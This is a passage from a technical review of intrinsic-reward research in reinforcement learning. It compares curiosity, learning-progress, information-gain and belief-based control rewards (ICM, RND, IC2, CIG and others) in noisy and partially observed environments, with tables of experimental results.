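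The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward agents for reaching states from which the future is hard to predict, partly because the rewards of ICM and RND tend toward zero. Their agents covered more ground in mazes than ICM and RND agents, and a simulated humanoid learned to escape one maze by jumping over the wall. In the comparison by Keller and colleagues, a version of the same reward gained only 0.8%. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that simple visit counts worked best in small grid worlds, with ICM close behind but slower. Both methods performed poorly when the agents saw the same worlds as images.

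Agents can also explore without a curiosity bonus. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), an agent without one did about as well in Craftax as agents with RND. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports that ICM and RND can slow learning when the task already gives frequent rewards.

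These comparisons mostly measure task scores or how much of an environment the agent covers. One test by Mohamed and colleagues comes closer to measuring control, because it counts how many different positions a robot arm moves a cube to. But an arm that keeps moving the cube somewhere new scores higher than one that puts it in place and leaves it there.

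## Experiments that add uncontrollable noise

The games in which curious agents have done well contain little randomness. Burda and colleagues never saw one of their agents get stuck on noise in a game, so they built an environment to provoke this behavior. Other researchers have since used similar tests to develop curiosity rewards that make agents less easily distracted by noise.

### The television in the maze

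The environment is a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stay still. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, plus a curiosity reward for its prediction errors. Agents with the curiosity reward usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without it never found the goal.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switches the television to a random channel. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning", both with ICM's features and with random ones. But the agents did sometimes learn to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough.

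These trained agents did better than the idealized entropy seeker, which divides its time among rooms in proportion to exp(h_i) and so hardly ever leaves a very noisy one. The goal may explain some of the difference, because an agent that happened to reach it got a reward unrelated to curiosity. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often curiosity alone would have got the agent away from the television.

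Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can face the same problem without true randomness if its model is too simple or if it can't see everything that matters. For example, a card-shuffling machine follows fixed rules, but its output looks random to anyone who can't see inside.

### Noise that is always on and noise the agent triggers

Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on with a remote control. The difference matters for ICM, whose features can leave out static that plays all the time. But if the picture changes only when the agent presses a button, the change helps the inverse model predict the action. The features then have to represent enough of the picture to detect the change, and the agent fails to predict the next picture.

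The remote lets the agent control whether the picture changes, but not what appears. Once the agent knows what the button does, it learns nothing more by pressing it.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a naturally occurring example of such noise in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. An ICM agent learned to keep driving in and out, dropping dynamite that exploded at times it couldn't predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. The agent constantly rearranged its surroundings but couldn't control the result, and its high score meant the behaviour could be mistaken for skill.

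### Subtracting the noise

One way to repair prediction-error curiosity is to estimate how much of each error is noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to forecast both the next image and its own squared error for each pixel. The reward, averaged over pixels, is

r = (s′ − ŝ′)² − η σ̂²

Here σ̂² is the forecast of the squared error due to noise, and η sets how much of it to subtract. The network learns both forecasts by minimizing

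(s′ − ŝ′)² / 2σ̂² + (λ/2) log σ̂²

On static, the network can shrink the first term by forecasting a large error. The second term penalizes large forecasts, so the network does better to forecast a small error for images it can predict. If λ is 1, the best σ̂² is the network's average squared error. For a pixel that is on or off at random, that is 0.25, and if η is also 1, the average reward is zero.

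Early in training, the network's average error comes from things it has not learned yet as well as from noise. If σ̂² adjusts faster than the image forecast improves, subtracting it also removes the reward for learnable things. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate the two cleanly, and that its noise estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

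The first test of the method used pairs of handwritten digits and no agent. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction network kept giving a much larger reward for the random pairs, while the corrected network came to reward both kinds equally.

The next experiment used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. This noise greatly reduced the number of states an ordinary prediction-error agent visited but hardly affected the corrected agent.

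In Mario and Space Invaders, the extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and the agents received no game reward. ICM and RND played better than the corrected agent when this action was unavailable, because predicting raw pixels put the corrected agent at a disadvantage. When the action was available, ICM and RND got trapped by the random photographs, and the corrected agent did best. RND's reward for noise should shrink as the images become familiar, but this takes a long time with a large collection of photographs.

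### Rewarding a change in beliefs

Another repair is to reward the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, measure this change in a short summary of the next state, which is cheaper than tracking beliefs about all of a network's weights:

r = D_KL( q(z′ | s, a, s′) ‖ p(z′ | s, a) )

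One network gives a distribution p over the summary z′ before the agent sees the next state, and another gives a distribution q afterwards. A third network reconstructs the state from z′, so z′ has to contain information about the state.

This test of the reward used Mountain Car, the valley-climbing task, with a meaningless number added to the observation and a remote control that randomizes the number. In one version the car freezes while the agent uses the remote, and in the other it keeps rolling without power. The car's possible positions and speeds are divided into 100 bins, and the table gives the percentage of bins each agent reached, averaged over eight runs.

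| Reward | No noise | Noise, car freezes | Noise, car rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| Information gain about network weights | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Disagreement between several models | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| RND | 67.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| ICM | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Random actions | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

ICM tied for the best result without noise, but did little better than random actions when a remote control and a rolling car added noise. Performance fell much less with the three rewards based on beliefs or disagreement, though the noise affected all three.

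In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) derived a similar reward from Friston's free-energy principle. Their "hidden state curiosity" uses the same kind of divergence, but the network has a memory of earlier observations, which helps when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

Tinker and colleagues' agent is a simulated duck in a T-shaped maze. The nearby exit is worth 1 point. The farther exit, behind an obstacle, is worth 0 or 10 points with equal probability. In half of the experiments, the walls near the worse exit changed colour at random on every step, whatever the duck did. The researchers trained 360 ducks of each type. The changing walls made prediction-error agents significantly less likely to learn to use the better exit, and some went round in circles by the walls. Agents with hidden-state curiosity did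 as well as they did without the changing walls. The placement of the noise matters, because a distraction beside the better exit might have helped the prediction-error agents find it.

Strictly, both of these rewards measure information about the present state of the world, not about its rules. If the summary recorded which random colour had just appeared, the agent would gain information from every look, like an agent rewarded for learning the lamp's current colour. The rewards resist noise only if the summary omits such details. Training encourages the model to omit them because it penalizes the same divergence that the agent tries to increase, and recording a detail the model couldn't have predicted adds to that penalty. Whether the model omits the detail depends on how large the penalty is compared with the benefit of a better reconstruction.

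### Rewarding learning progress

A numerical example shows why learning progress should solve the problem. Suppose a screen has 200 pixels, each either 0 or 1, and shows either static or a fixed picture with half its pixels set to 1. The model first predicts 0 for every pixel. In each update, it sees many frames and moves its prediction for each pixel halfway to that pixel's average over those frames. The table gives the expected total squared error on a new frame and how much it fell in the latest update.

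| Updates | Error on static | Fall | Error on fixed picture | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 2 | 53.1 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After ten updates, the model can do no better on static than predict 1/2 for every pixel, which leaves an error of 50 on every frame. An agent rewarded for prediction error would receive 50 per frame for as long as it watched, while an agent rewarded for learning progress would receive nothing.

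However, an agent rewarded for progress can still earn reward from static if it measures progress on the frame it has just trained on. Suppose its model has settled on 1/2 for every pixel, then trains on a single frame and moves its predictions a tenth of the way towards it. The model's error on that frame falls from 50 to 40.5. The agent would therefore earn about 9.5 from every frame of static, even though the model's expected error on the next frame rises slightly, to 50.5.

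Hou and colleagues avoid this problem in their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, by measuring the current model's error on observations it has not yet trained on:

r = g(o, a) − log(current mean squared error)

Here g is the second network's estimate of the logarithm of the previous model's error, given the observation o and the action a. The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportion by which the error falls. In the fourth update of the example, the error falls by only twice as much for the picture as for static, but the reward with logarithms is 1.39 for the picture and 0.01 for static.

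In the handwritten-digit test, this reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The reward from Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps to reach zero, and before then it differed between the two kinds.

The next test was a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states an agent can visit. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode did slightly better than the others, reaching 1,276 states on average. Learning Progress Monitoring outperformed the other methods when noise was added, reaching 1,434 states with a wall of static that was always on and 1,340 with an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph.

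Hou and colleagues also ran a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which using the remote freezes the car and makes the whole observation random. Their agent's coverage fell from 77% to 67%, while the coverage of an agent rewarded for disagreement between models fell from 91% to 61%. Their agent's six-point lead under noise is uncertain because there were only five runs and its results varied widely. The subtraction method's coverage fell from 33% to 13%, although noise had barely affected that method in the grid worlds of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. Researchers usually tune a new method more carefully than its rivals, so these comparisons probably favour whichever method is new.

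In Montezuma's Revenge, the intrinsic reward faded as the explored rooms became familiar, then rose again when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps. An ideal learning-progress reward should behave this way, disappearing when there is nothing left to learn and returning when there is something new.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, ask how much the agent could still learn in total, instead of how much it learned in the latest update. If an error falls from 100 to 25 to 6.3 and eventually to 0, the separate falls add up to 100 − 0, because the intermediate values cancel. The total future progress is therefore the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. A second network, the critic, estimates that final error:

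r = current error − critic's estimate of the final error

At the start of the numerical example, this reward would be 100 for the fixed picture and 50 for static. It is close to the subtraction method, but a separate network estimates the noise. That network only has to learn how predictable each place is, which is easier than learning what will appear there.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the agent in a 30 by 30 grid where each cell shows it 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell shows the same pattern on every visit, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern each time. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the learnable half. The error is the square root of the squared error summed over the 200 pixels, so a model that predicts 1/2 for every pixel has an error of √50, or about 7.07.

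| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| The same reward with the true noise level | 1.74 |

The prediction-error agent learned essentially nothing about the learnable half because it moved to the random half within the first few thousand steps and stayed there. RND's result depended almost entirely on whether its input was the pixels or the position. The one-step version of learning progress, which tests the model on the frame it has just trained on, did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to a single sample being unreliable, and the false progress in the numerical example may also contribute.

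Bhaskara and Wang's critic estimated the noise level in the random cells to within 5% of its true value after 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for the agent that knew the noise level. Random movement is hard to beat in this grid, which has no walls. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in a more complex environment.

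A drawback of subtracting the final error is that the agent stops seeking out anything too complicated for its model, as if it were noise. In practice, the critic estimates the error that this particular model will be left with, including error from patterns that a better model could learn. Bhaskara and Wang, however, consider ignoring such patterns an efficient use of a limited model.

### How close these rewards come to information gain

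*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* analyzes rewards that an agent can compute from the predictions of a sequence model, such as a transformer, without retraining it. If the model's predictions are ideal, the expected surprise of an observation is exactly the information gain plus the entropy of the noise. The paper proposes a reward that should remove the noise term, by asking how much an observation helps to predict everything that comes after it:

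r_t = Σ [ log p(later state | full history) − log p(later state | history without s_t) ]

The sum covers all later states in the episode. A frame of static doesn't help the agent predict the next one, so it adds nothing to the sum. But an observation can help the agent predict the future even if the agent learns no rules from it. Suppose a television jumps to one of eight random channels and stays there for the next step. Seeing the new channel makes the next frame predictable and adds 3 bits, even if the agent already knows exactly how the television works.

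The paper proves that, in random environments where each state depends on the last, no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions always equals the information gain on average. Noise that lingers, such as drifting smoke or a slowly changing crowd, can therefore still attract an agent that has learned to ignore static.

The results are better when each trial is independent of the last, as in many scientific experiments. On average, the reward then never exceeds the information gain, and it approaches the information gain as the episode gets longer. Another reward, a form of learning progress, is never less than the information gain.

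The experiments covered only independent trials, and none included lingering noise. In one, the agent measured an unknown function at points of its choice, and some regions gave much noisier measurements than others. In another, it played the code-breaking game Mastermind, with one colour that made the feedback unreliable. In the third, it played a game of discovering how potions transform stones, with one unreliable type of stone. Agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as the others in the noise-free versions of the two games. In all three noisy experiments, they did worse than choosing at random, while agents given the new reward or rewarded for learning progress still did well.

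Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, approximate information gain in sequential environments by training five models of the world and measuring how much they disagree. The models disagree about things they have seen too little of. On static, they should all arrive at the same average prediction, so the disagreement disappears. The conditional information gain (CIG) reward for step t of a planned sequence is

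r_t = log( K_tt + σ²d − kᵀ K̃⁻¹ k )

K_tt is the disagreement about that step, and σ²d is an estimate of the noise, where d is the number of values the models predict. The last term removes the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already cover. In that term, k and K̃ represent how the disagreements at different steps are related. For example, an agent that doesn't know how heavy a cube is would learn this by lifting it once, so most of the reward for a plan to lift it five times comes from the first lift.

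Joseph and colleagues tested the CIG reward on twelve tasks, five of which included noise triggered by the agent's own actions. In the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, the success rates of ICM, RND and three other methods fell to almost zero. Only CIG and an older reward based on disagreement kept succeeding, and CIG did better in all three tasks. Without noise, a method that seeks varied states succeeded about twice as often as CIG in one of these tasks, but it lost this advantage when the researchers added noise. In a maze for a four-legged robot, CIG covered nearly as much ground with noise as without it.

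The noise had less effect in a puzzle with nine buttons, where even RND kept most of its coverage. One combined method did better with noise than without it, which Joseph and colleagues can't explain.

Rewards based on disagreement are immune to this kind of noise only once each model has seen enough of it, although they have been described as immune by construction. If each model estimates the average value of a random pixel from its own sample of 25 frames, the estimates are typically off by 0.1, and it takes 2,500 frames to reduce this to 0.01. Until then, the models still disagree about static. This may be why the disagreement agents lost between 15% and 33% of their coverage in the two noisy Mountain Car studies.

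CIG is also only loosely tied to true information gain. Five models can represent at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of uncertainty about which of them is right, so a single observation can use up the whole reward. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by simplifying the calculation, but the simplified objective is no longer a formal upper bound on the information gain. When they removed the simplification in the robot maze, the agent stopped exploring early in training.

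### Ignoring noise and stopping it

Most of these studies measure how many places an agent visits, how accurate its model becomes or how well it scores. They seldom measure whether it acts to reduce or avoid the noise. In most of the tests, the agent's own action triggers the noise, and the agent can prevent it by not taking that action. An agent that is indifferent to noise may therefore behave the same way as one that avoids it. Where the noise is built into a place, the agent can stay away from the place but can't stop the noise. The walls around the duck change colour whatever the duck does, and an agent in Bhaskara and Wang's grid can change only its own position.

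The rewards give agents little reason to stop noise. As in the lamp example, an agent rewarded for information gain might try an off switch once, but it would have no reason to leave the television off. It would have a reason to stop noise that hides something learnable, such as a loud fan that drowns out a conversation. None of the tests with constant noise included noise of this kind, although experiments that combine curiosity with surprise minimization do give agents a switch that stops the noise.

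There is slightly more evidence about control of the rest of the world. In two of their tasks, Joseph and colleagues counted the arrangements of objects an agent produced. CIG moved three cubes into more arrangements than any other method. In the button puzzle, where each press also flips the neighbouring buttons, it produced about as many arrangements as the method that seeks varied states, with roughly a tenth of the button flips. This suggests that ignoring redundant information makes an agent's actions more selective. But both tasks, like the cube test of Mohamed and colleagues, measure how much the agent varies the arrangement, not whether it can maintain one.

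In Bank Heist, the agent became less disruptive when Mavor-Parker and colleagues corrected ICM to remove the reward for noise. It stopped repeatedly leaving the maze to reshuffle the banks and explored more of the maze instead. It also scored poorly, because the correction gave it no new reason to rob the banks.

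## Experiments where the agent sees only part of its world

The experiments with noise seldom measured whether an agent acts to stop a disturbance. Rhinehart and colleagues measured this by counting the moving things that agents with different intrinsic rewards froze, trapped or shot. Each agent saw only what was near it or in front of it, so it could also avoid seeing a disturbance by moving or turning away. They call their method IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture).

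### The goat and the fence

An agent's belief is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states of its world, given everything it has seen and done.

Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate this with an agent near a tree and a goat. While the agent chops down the tree, the goat wanders out of view, and the agent becomes less certain where the goat is. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by finding the goat, but the uncertainty grows again once the agent looks away. If the agent builds a fence around the goat, it knows roughly where the goat is even when it isn't looking.

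The agent's behavior depends on what it is rewarded for keeping predictable. If the reward depends only on its next observation, the agent can move to a quiet spot and ignore the goat. If the agent is rewarded for being certain about the hidden state, it has to find the goat and keep watching it, but the goat can keep moving as long as it moves predictably. If the agent is rewarded for keeping its beliefs the same over time, even a predictable goat is a problem, and the agent has a reason to build the fence.

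The idea comes partly from Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in physics in which a demon watches gas molecules bounce around a divided container and opens and closes a door until they are all on one side. The demon can make the gas more orderly only because it knows where the molecules are. The link to reinforcement learning is informal, as the paper acknowledges.

### Four rewards based on beliefs

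Let q_t be the agent's belief about the hidden state z at step t, p_t its forecast of that state before seeing the new image, and q̄ the average of its beliefs over the episode so far.

**Certainty** pays for a narrow belief at the present moment:

r = −H(q_t)

**State information gain** pays for how much the new image changes the forecast:

r = D_KL( q_t ‖ p_t )

**Niche creation** pays for believing what the agent has believed for most of the episode. It is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs instead of observed states:

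r = E_{q_t}[ log q̄(z) ]

**IC2** pays for a belief that stays close to the average belief, however narrow or wide both are:

r = −D_KL( q_t ‖ q̄ ) = E_{q_t}[ log q̄(z) − log q_t(z) ]

The last three are easy to confuse with the first, but over a whole episode they are related by a simple formula. The entropy of the average belief is

H(q̄) = average H(q_t) + average D_KL( q_t ‖ q̄ )

The first term is the agent's uncertainty at a typical moment, and the second is how much its beliefs vary over time. The certainty reward reduces the first term, IC2 reduces the second, and niche creation reduces both. Rhinehart and colleagues describe their goal as minimizing the sum of the two terms, and niche creation matches that goal more closely than IC2 does. IC2 equals niche creation plus H(q_t), a bonus for being uncertain now. Rhinehart and colleagues intend this bonus to encourage exploration, so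 that the agent might find a broader niche.

To compare the rewards numerically in the goat example, suppose there are eight fields in a ring and the goat moves at random into one of the two neighbouring fields at each step. The table gives the reward per step, in bits, after the agent has kept up each behaviour for a long time. The third row instead assumes a goat that always walks round the ring in the same direction. The last column adds niche creation to state information gain, a combination the study also tested.

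| Situation | Certainty | State information gain | Niche creation | IC2 | Niche creation + information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores the goat | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Agent follows the wandering goat | 0 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Goat walks a known circuit | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Agent fences the goat in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for state information gain gets the most reward by following a wandering goat, and fencing the goat in would remove the agent's only source of reward. A reward for certainty is the same whether the agent follows the goat or fences it in.

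The niche creation reward is highest when the agent fences in the goat, but until the fence is up, it is no higher for following the goat than for ignoring it. The combined reward is also highest when the goat is fenced in, but it gives the agent some reward for following the goat, which brings the agent close enough to fence it in.

IC2's formula allows a version of the dark-room solution. An agent that never looks for the goat always believes that the goat could be anywhere, and since this belief never changes, the agent gets the best possible reward. This solution is fragile, because every accidental glimpse of the goat narrows the belief, which then spreads out again.

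### Why a second policy explores

The agents have to learn their beliefs from camera images. Rhinehart and colleagues use a latent state-space model, a set of networks that summarizes the hidden state as 16 variables with 16 possible values each. At every step:

1. One network forecasts the next hidden state from the previous one and the agent's action.
2. Another corrects the forecast using the new image, and the result is the agent's belief.
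3. A third reconstructs the image from the hidden state.

Training improves the reconstruction and penalizes the gap between the forecast and the corrected belief. The policy takes the belief as input, which gives the agent a memory of things it can no longer see.

All of these rewards depend on what the agent's model represents. If the agent has never come across a goat, its model contains no uncertainty about goats, so it can get a good reward by standing still.

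The researchers therefore train two policies. The exploring policy is rewarded when seven versions of the forecasting network disagree about the next hidden state, which approximates information gain about the world's rules. The control policy is rewarded with one of the formulas above. In each round of training, each policy plays 20 episodes. The model learns from all 40, but the control policy learns to act only from its own episodes.

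*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), a later study of empowerment, adds information gain to the agent's reward for a similar reason. The agent needs a good model of the world's dynamics to calculate its empowerment, and information gain improves this model.

### Particles, monsters and a bouncing box

The researchers chose environments with moving things that the agent can affect but can't always see.

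- **TwoRoom** is a grid with an empty "dark" room and a busy room where particles drift around and bounce off the walls. The agent can move, do nothing, or tag the particles within view, which freezes them permanently. The small version has 5 by 5 cells, two particles and a 3 by 3 view. The large version has 15 by 15 cells, five particles and a 5 by 5 view. An episode lasts 100 steps.
- **DefendTheCenter** is a circular arena in the shooter game Doom. Monsters approach a player who can turn left, turn right or shoot, but cannot move from the spot. An episode lasts 500 steps.
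- **OneRoomCapture3D** is a large room with a bouncing box. The agent can freeze the box when it is nearby or hold it against a wall. An episode lasts 150 steps.

No agent trained on an intrinsic reward had access to the measures of control. For each method, the researchers trained three agents with different random seeds and tested each agent in 50 episodes after 5 million steps.

For comparison, the researchers included SMiRL applied to the camera images, an agent rewarded for an estimate of its empowerment, and a random policy. The oracle follows a script with access to the objects' true positions, except in Doom, where they trained it on the game's reward.

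| Reward | Particles frozen, small world | Particles frozen, large world | Time box captured | Monsters shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| State information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on images | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
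| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

IC2 was the only intrinsic reward that clearly beat random actions in every column. In Doom, its agent matched the oracle. The agent usually kept turning in one direction and shot the monsters as they appeared.

The random policy is a fairly strong baseline. One of its six actions in TwoRoom is tagging, and the particles are often within reach in a 5 by 5 world, so it freezes most of them by chance. An agent that does worse must have learned a behavior that reduces tagging, such as staying away from the particles or not tagging them when they are near.

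### The agents that hid

Rhinehart and colleagues report that the SMiRL agent tended to hide from moving things. In TwoRoom, it often went to the dark room and left the particles drifting. The same reward produced nearly perfect play in Tetris, where the agent always sees the whole board.

The paper uses this result to criticize Friston's argument that the entropy of an agent's sensations limits the entropy of the hidden states that cause them. If so, an agent that made its sensations more predictable would also make the world more predictable. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one mapping between states and sensations, which fails when something can move without the agent sensing it.

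Switching from images to beliefs did not solve the problem by itself. In the large version of TwoRoom, the niche-creation agent froze no particles and had essentially none in view. In Doom, it shot the monsters it could see at the start. Because the game has no action for doing nothing, it then turned left and right one step at a time, which kept its view on the area it had just cleared.

In the small world, the certainty agent had the particles in view only 1% of the time, compared with 28% for random actions. This is hard to explain, because the agent is penalized for uncertainty about where the particles are, which in theory should make it look for them. Perhaps its model gave overconfident beliefs about particles the agent hadn't seen for a while, or stopped representing them. The control measures can't distinguish these explanations.

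### The agent that watched

The agent rewarded for state information gain found the moving things and mostly left them alone. In the small version of TwoRoom, it kept the particles in view 55% of the time, about twice as often as random actions did, and froze none of them. In Doom, it turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth with the monster in the centre. It had more monsters in view than the random policy but shot almost none.

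The reward explains this behaviour. A nearby monster moves unpredictably and fills much of the image, so each new frame corrects the model's forecast. In one Doom episode the researchers plotted, the reward rose when a monster appeared close by and fell when a shot removed it. Shooting a monster therefore reduces this agent's future reward.

The pattern is less clear in the other two worlds. The information-gain agent looked at the objects more than the random policy did, but it captured the box 57% of the time and froze 26% of the particles in the large TwoRoom, almost the same as the random policy.

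Not every agent with this kind of reward watches whatever moves unpredictably. Tinker and colleagues' duck agents had a very similar reward but ignored the changing walls, perhaps because a model can leave out a wall's colour more easily than a monster that fills the screen.

In other settings, an agent has to handle an object to learn about it. *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) rewards a robot for reducing its uncertainty about how an object's parts move, in addition to a reward for the task. The robot can finish learning how the parts move, unlike the position of a monster.

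An agent that acts to gain information may still achieve little. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) found that people who reached more varied states, or had more empowerment, also accomplished more in an open-world game. Information gain was less closely related to what they accomplished, possibly because players can gain a lot of information by trying many actions that have no effect.

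### The agents that took control

The agent rewarded for niche creation plus information gain controlled the particles and the box about as well as the IC2 agent. In their summary of the results, Rhinehart and colleagues say that both agents also shot monsters, but their measurements show that the agent with the combined reward shot none. It watched the monsters instead, and the researchers suspect that the information-gain term outweighed the niche-creation term in Doom.

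The IC2 agent usually walked up to the box and froze it. The combined agent trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box moved back and forth at every step. The researchers suggest that the moving box kept supplying information. The combined agent held the box 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the IC2 agent, but the box's position varied almost as much as it did under random actions. Some of the combined agent's training runs also went badly, which raised the average variation.

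In sample episodes, both the niche-creation reward and the IC2 reward fell while the agent was approaching the box and rose once the box was stuck. As with the lamp switch, trapping the box makes up for the lost reward only if enough of the episode is left.

These agents were far from full control in the large TwoRoom. The IC2 agent froze more than half of the particles, but the entropy of their positions was 3.13, compared with 3.40 under random actions and 1.02 for the oracle. One likely reason is that the entropy covers the whole episode, so a particle that the agent freezes late has already been to many places. In the small world, IC2's entropy was 0.22, close to the oracle's 0.13 and far below the 1.19 under random actions.

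The empowerment agent did not gain control. In the small TwoRoom, it had the particles in view 46% of the time but froze none of them, much as an ideal empowerment agent would stay near a lamp switch without pressing it. The reward may also have been a poor estimate of the agent's empowerment. Keller and colleagues found that empowerment and similar rewards, which reward agents for being able to have distinguishable effects, did badly when agents learned from images, and they suspect that the methods for estimating those effects are at fault. In Doom, the empowerment agent shot slightly more monsters than the random policy.

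### Which entropy the agent reduces

The five belief-based rewards are a well-controlled comparison because the agents share the same kind of model, exploring policy and learning algorithm, and differ only in the formula for the control policy's reward. Certainty and IC2 both reward a kind of predictability, yet in the small TwoRoom one agent froze 6% of the particles and the other 95%. Which variable the agent keeps steady therefore matters as much as whether it seeks or avoids surprise.

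The comparison with SMiRL is harder to interpret because the niche-creation agent differs both in what it keeps steady and in having a learned model. Niche creation also did worse than SMiRL in two of the four columns. The results therefore don't support the simple conclusion that applying surprise minimization to beliefs is enough to make it work.

The three rewards that only penalize unpredictability (SMiRL, certainty and niche creation) did worse than random actions in every column. The two successful rewards add a term to niche creation to draw the agent toward what it doesn't know. IC2 adds the agent's current uncertainty, and the combined reward adds how much it has just learned.

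It is still unclear why IC2 works so well. Rhinehart and colleagues think its uncertainty bonus makes the agent look for surprising monsters more often than niche creation does. But the bonus also makes ignoring the goat as good as fencing it in. The trained agents may have avoided this solution because they couldn't help seeing the moving things from time to time. In Doom the monsters come to the player, and in the small TwoRoom the agent sees up to 9 of the 25 cells at once. This explanation fits the large TwoRoom less well, because there the niche-creation agent avoided the particles entirely and the IC2 agent did not.

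Choosing the variable also takes some knowledge of the environment. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) argues that existing intrinsic rewards all leave this choice to a designer, and so still require the expertise they were supposed to replace. It proposes a reward that depends only on the system's dynamics. Robots trained with this reward learned to balance, but no one has compared it with IC2 on moving objects.

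### How far the results reach

The worlds are small, and the researchers built TwoRoom and the box room for these experiments. In both, one button permanently stops a moving object, so an agent that gets close enough needs no further skill to control it. Few real disturbances can be stopped this easily. These worlds also contain little else for the agent to be uncertain about, whereas an agent on a busy street would have to choose which of many moving objects to control.

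Three training runs per method are few for reinforcement learning, where results often vary a lot between runs. Testing each trained agent for 50 episodes measures that agent's behaviour more precisely, but it doesn't show what another training run would have produced. The large differences, such as 95% against 6%, are probably real. The ranking of IC2 and the combined reward is less certain, because it changes from one world to another.

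A deeper limit is that the reward depends on the learned model. It measures the entropy of the model's beliefs, which matches the entropy of the world only if the model keeps track of things out of view. The control policy can't adjust the model's weights to make those beliefs steadier, and the exploring policy keeps bringing in data about moving things. But every belief-based agent in the study had an exploring policy, so the experiments don't show how much of the result depends on it. Rhinehart and colleagues expect better models to improve their method, but they warn against using it around other robots or living things without safeguards.

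Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison. Later studies cover parts of it:

- *From Curiosity to Competence* compares novelty, information gain and empowerment, but has no surprise-minimizing agent.
- Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, gives agents beliefs about hidden states and compares active inference with empowerment and with a reward for varied future paths. The agents look for food, and nothing in the comparison measures whether they stabilize moving objects.
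- Furutanpey and Dustdar combine information gain with a penalty for randomness, but their agents see the whole grid, so they leave out information about the present state.

The closest support comes from agents that also have a task. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023), an agent has to reach a goal among moving obstacles and can stop them all with a switch. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, or 0.95 if the agent used the switch. Ordinary agents learned to dodge the obstacles, while agents with an extra reward for predictable dynamics consistently went to the switch first and then crossed freely.

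That reward is based on the entropy rate, which is how unpredictable the next state is given the present one. Like the certainty reward, it does not penalize change that follows a known rule. It still led the agent to use the switch, because these obstacles moved at random and the agent had to cross their path to reach the goal. The certainty agent in TwoRoom had no such goal to reach, so it could stay out of the busy room for the whole episode.

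## Experiments that combine seeking and avoiding surprise

In the partially observed worlds, the two rewards that led to control both encouraged the agent to keep its beliefs steady and to approach things it couldn't predict. Berseth and colleagues had likewise added a novelty bonus to get the SMiRL agent across the haunted house. Several later methods build both drives into the agent from the start, which helps show whether either drive is enough alone.

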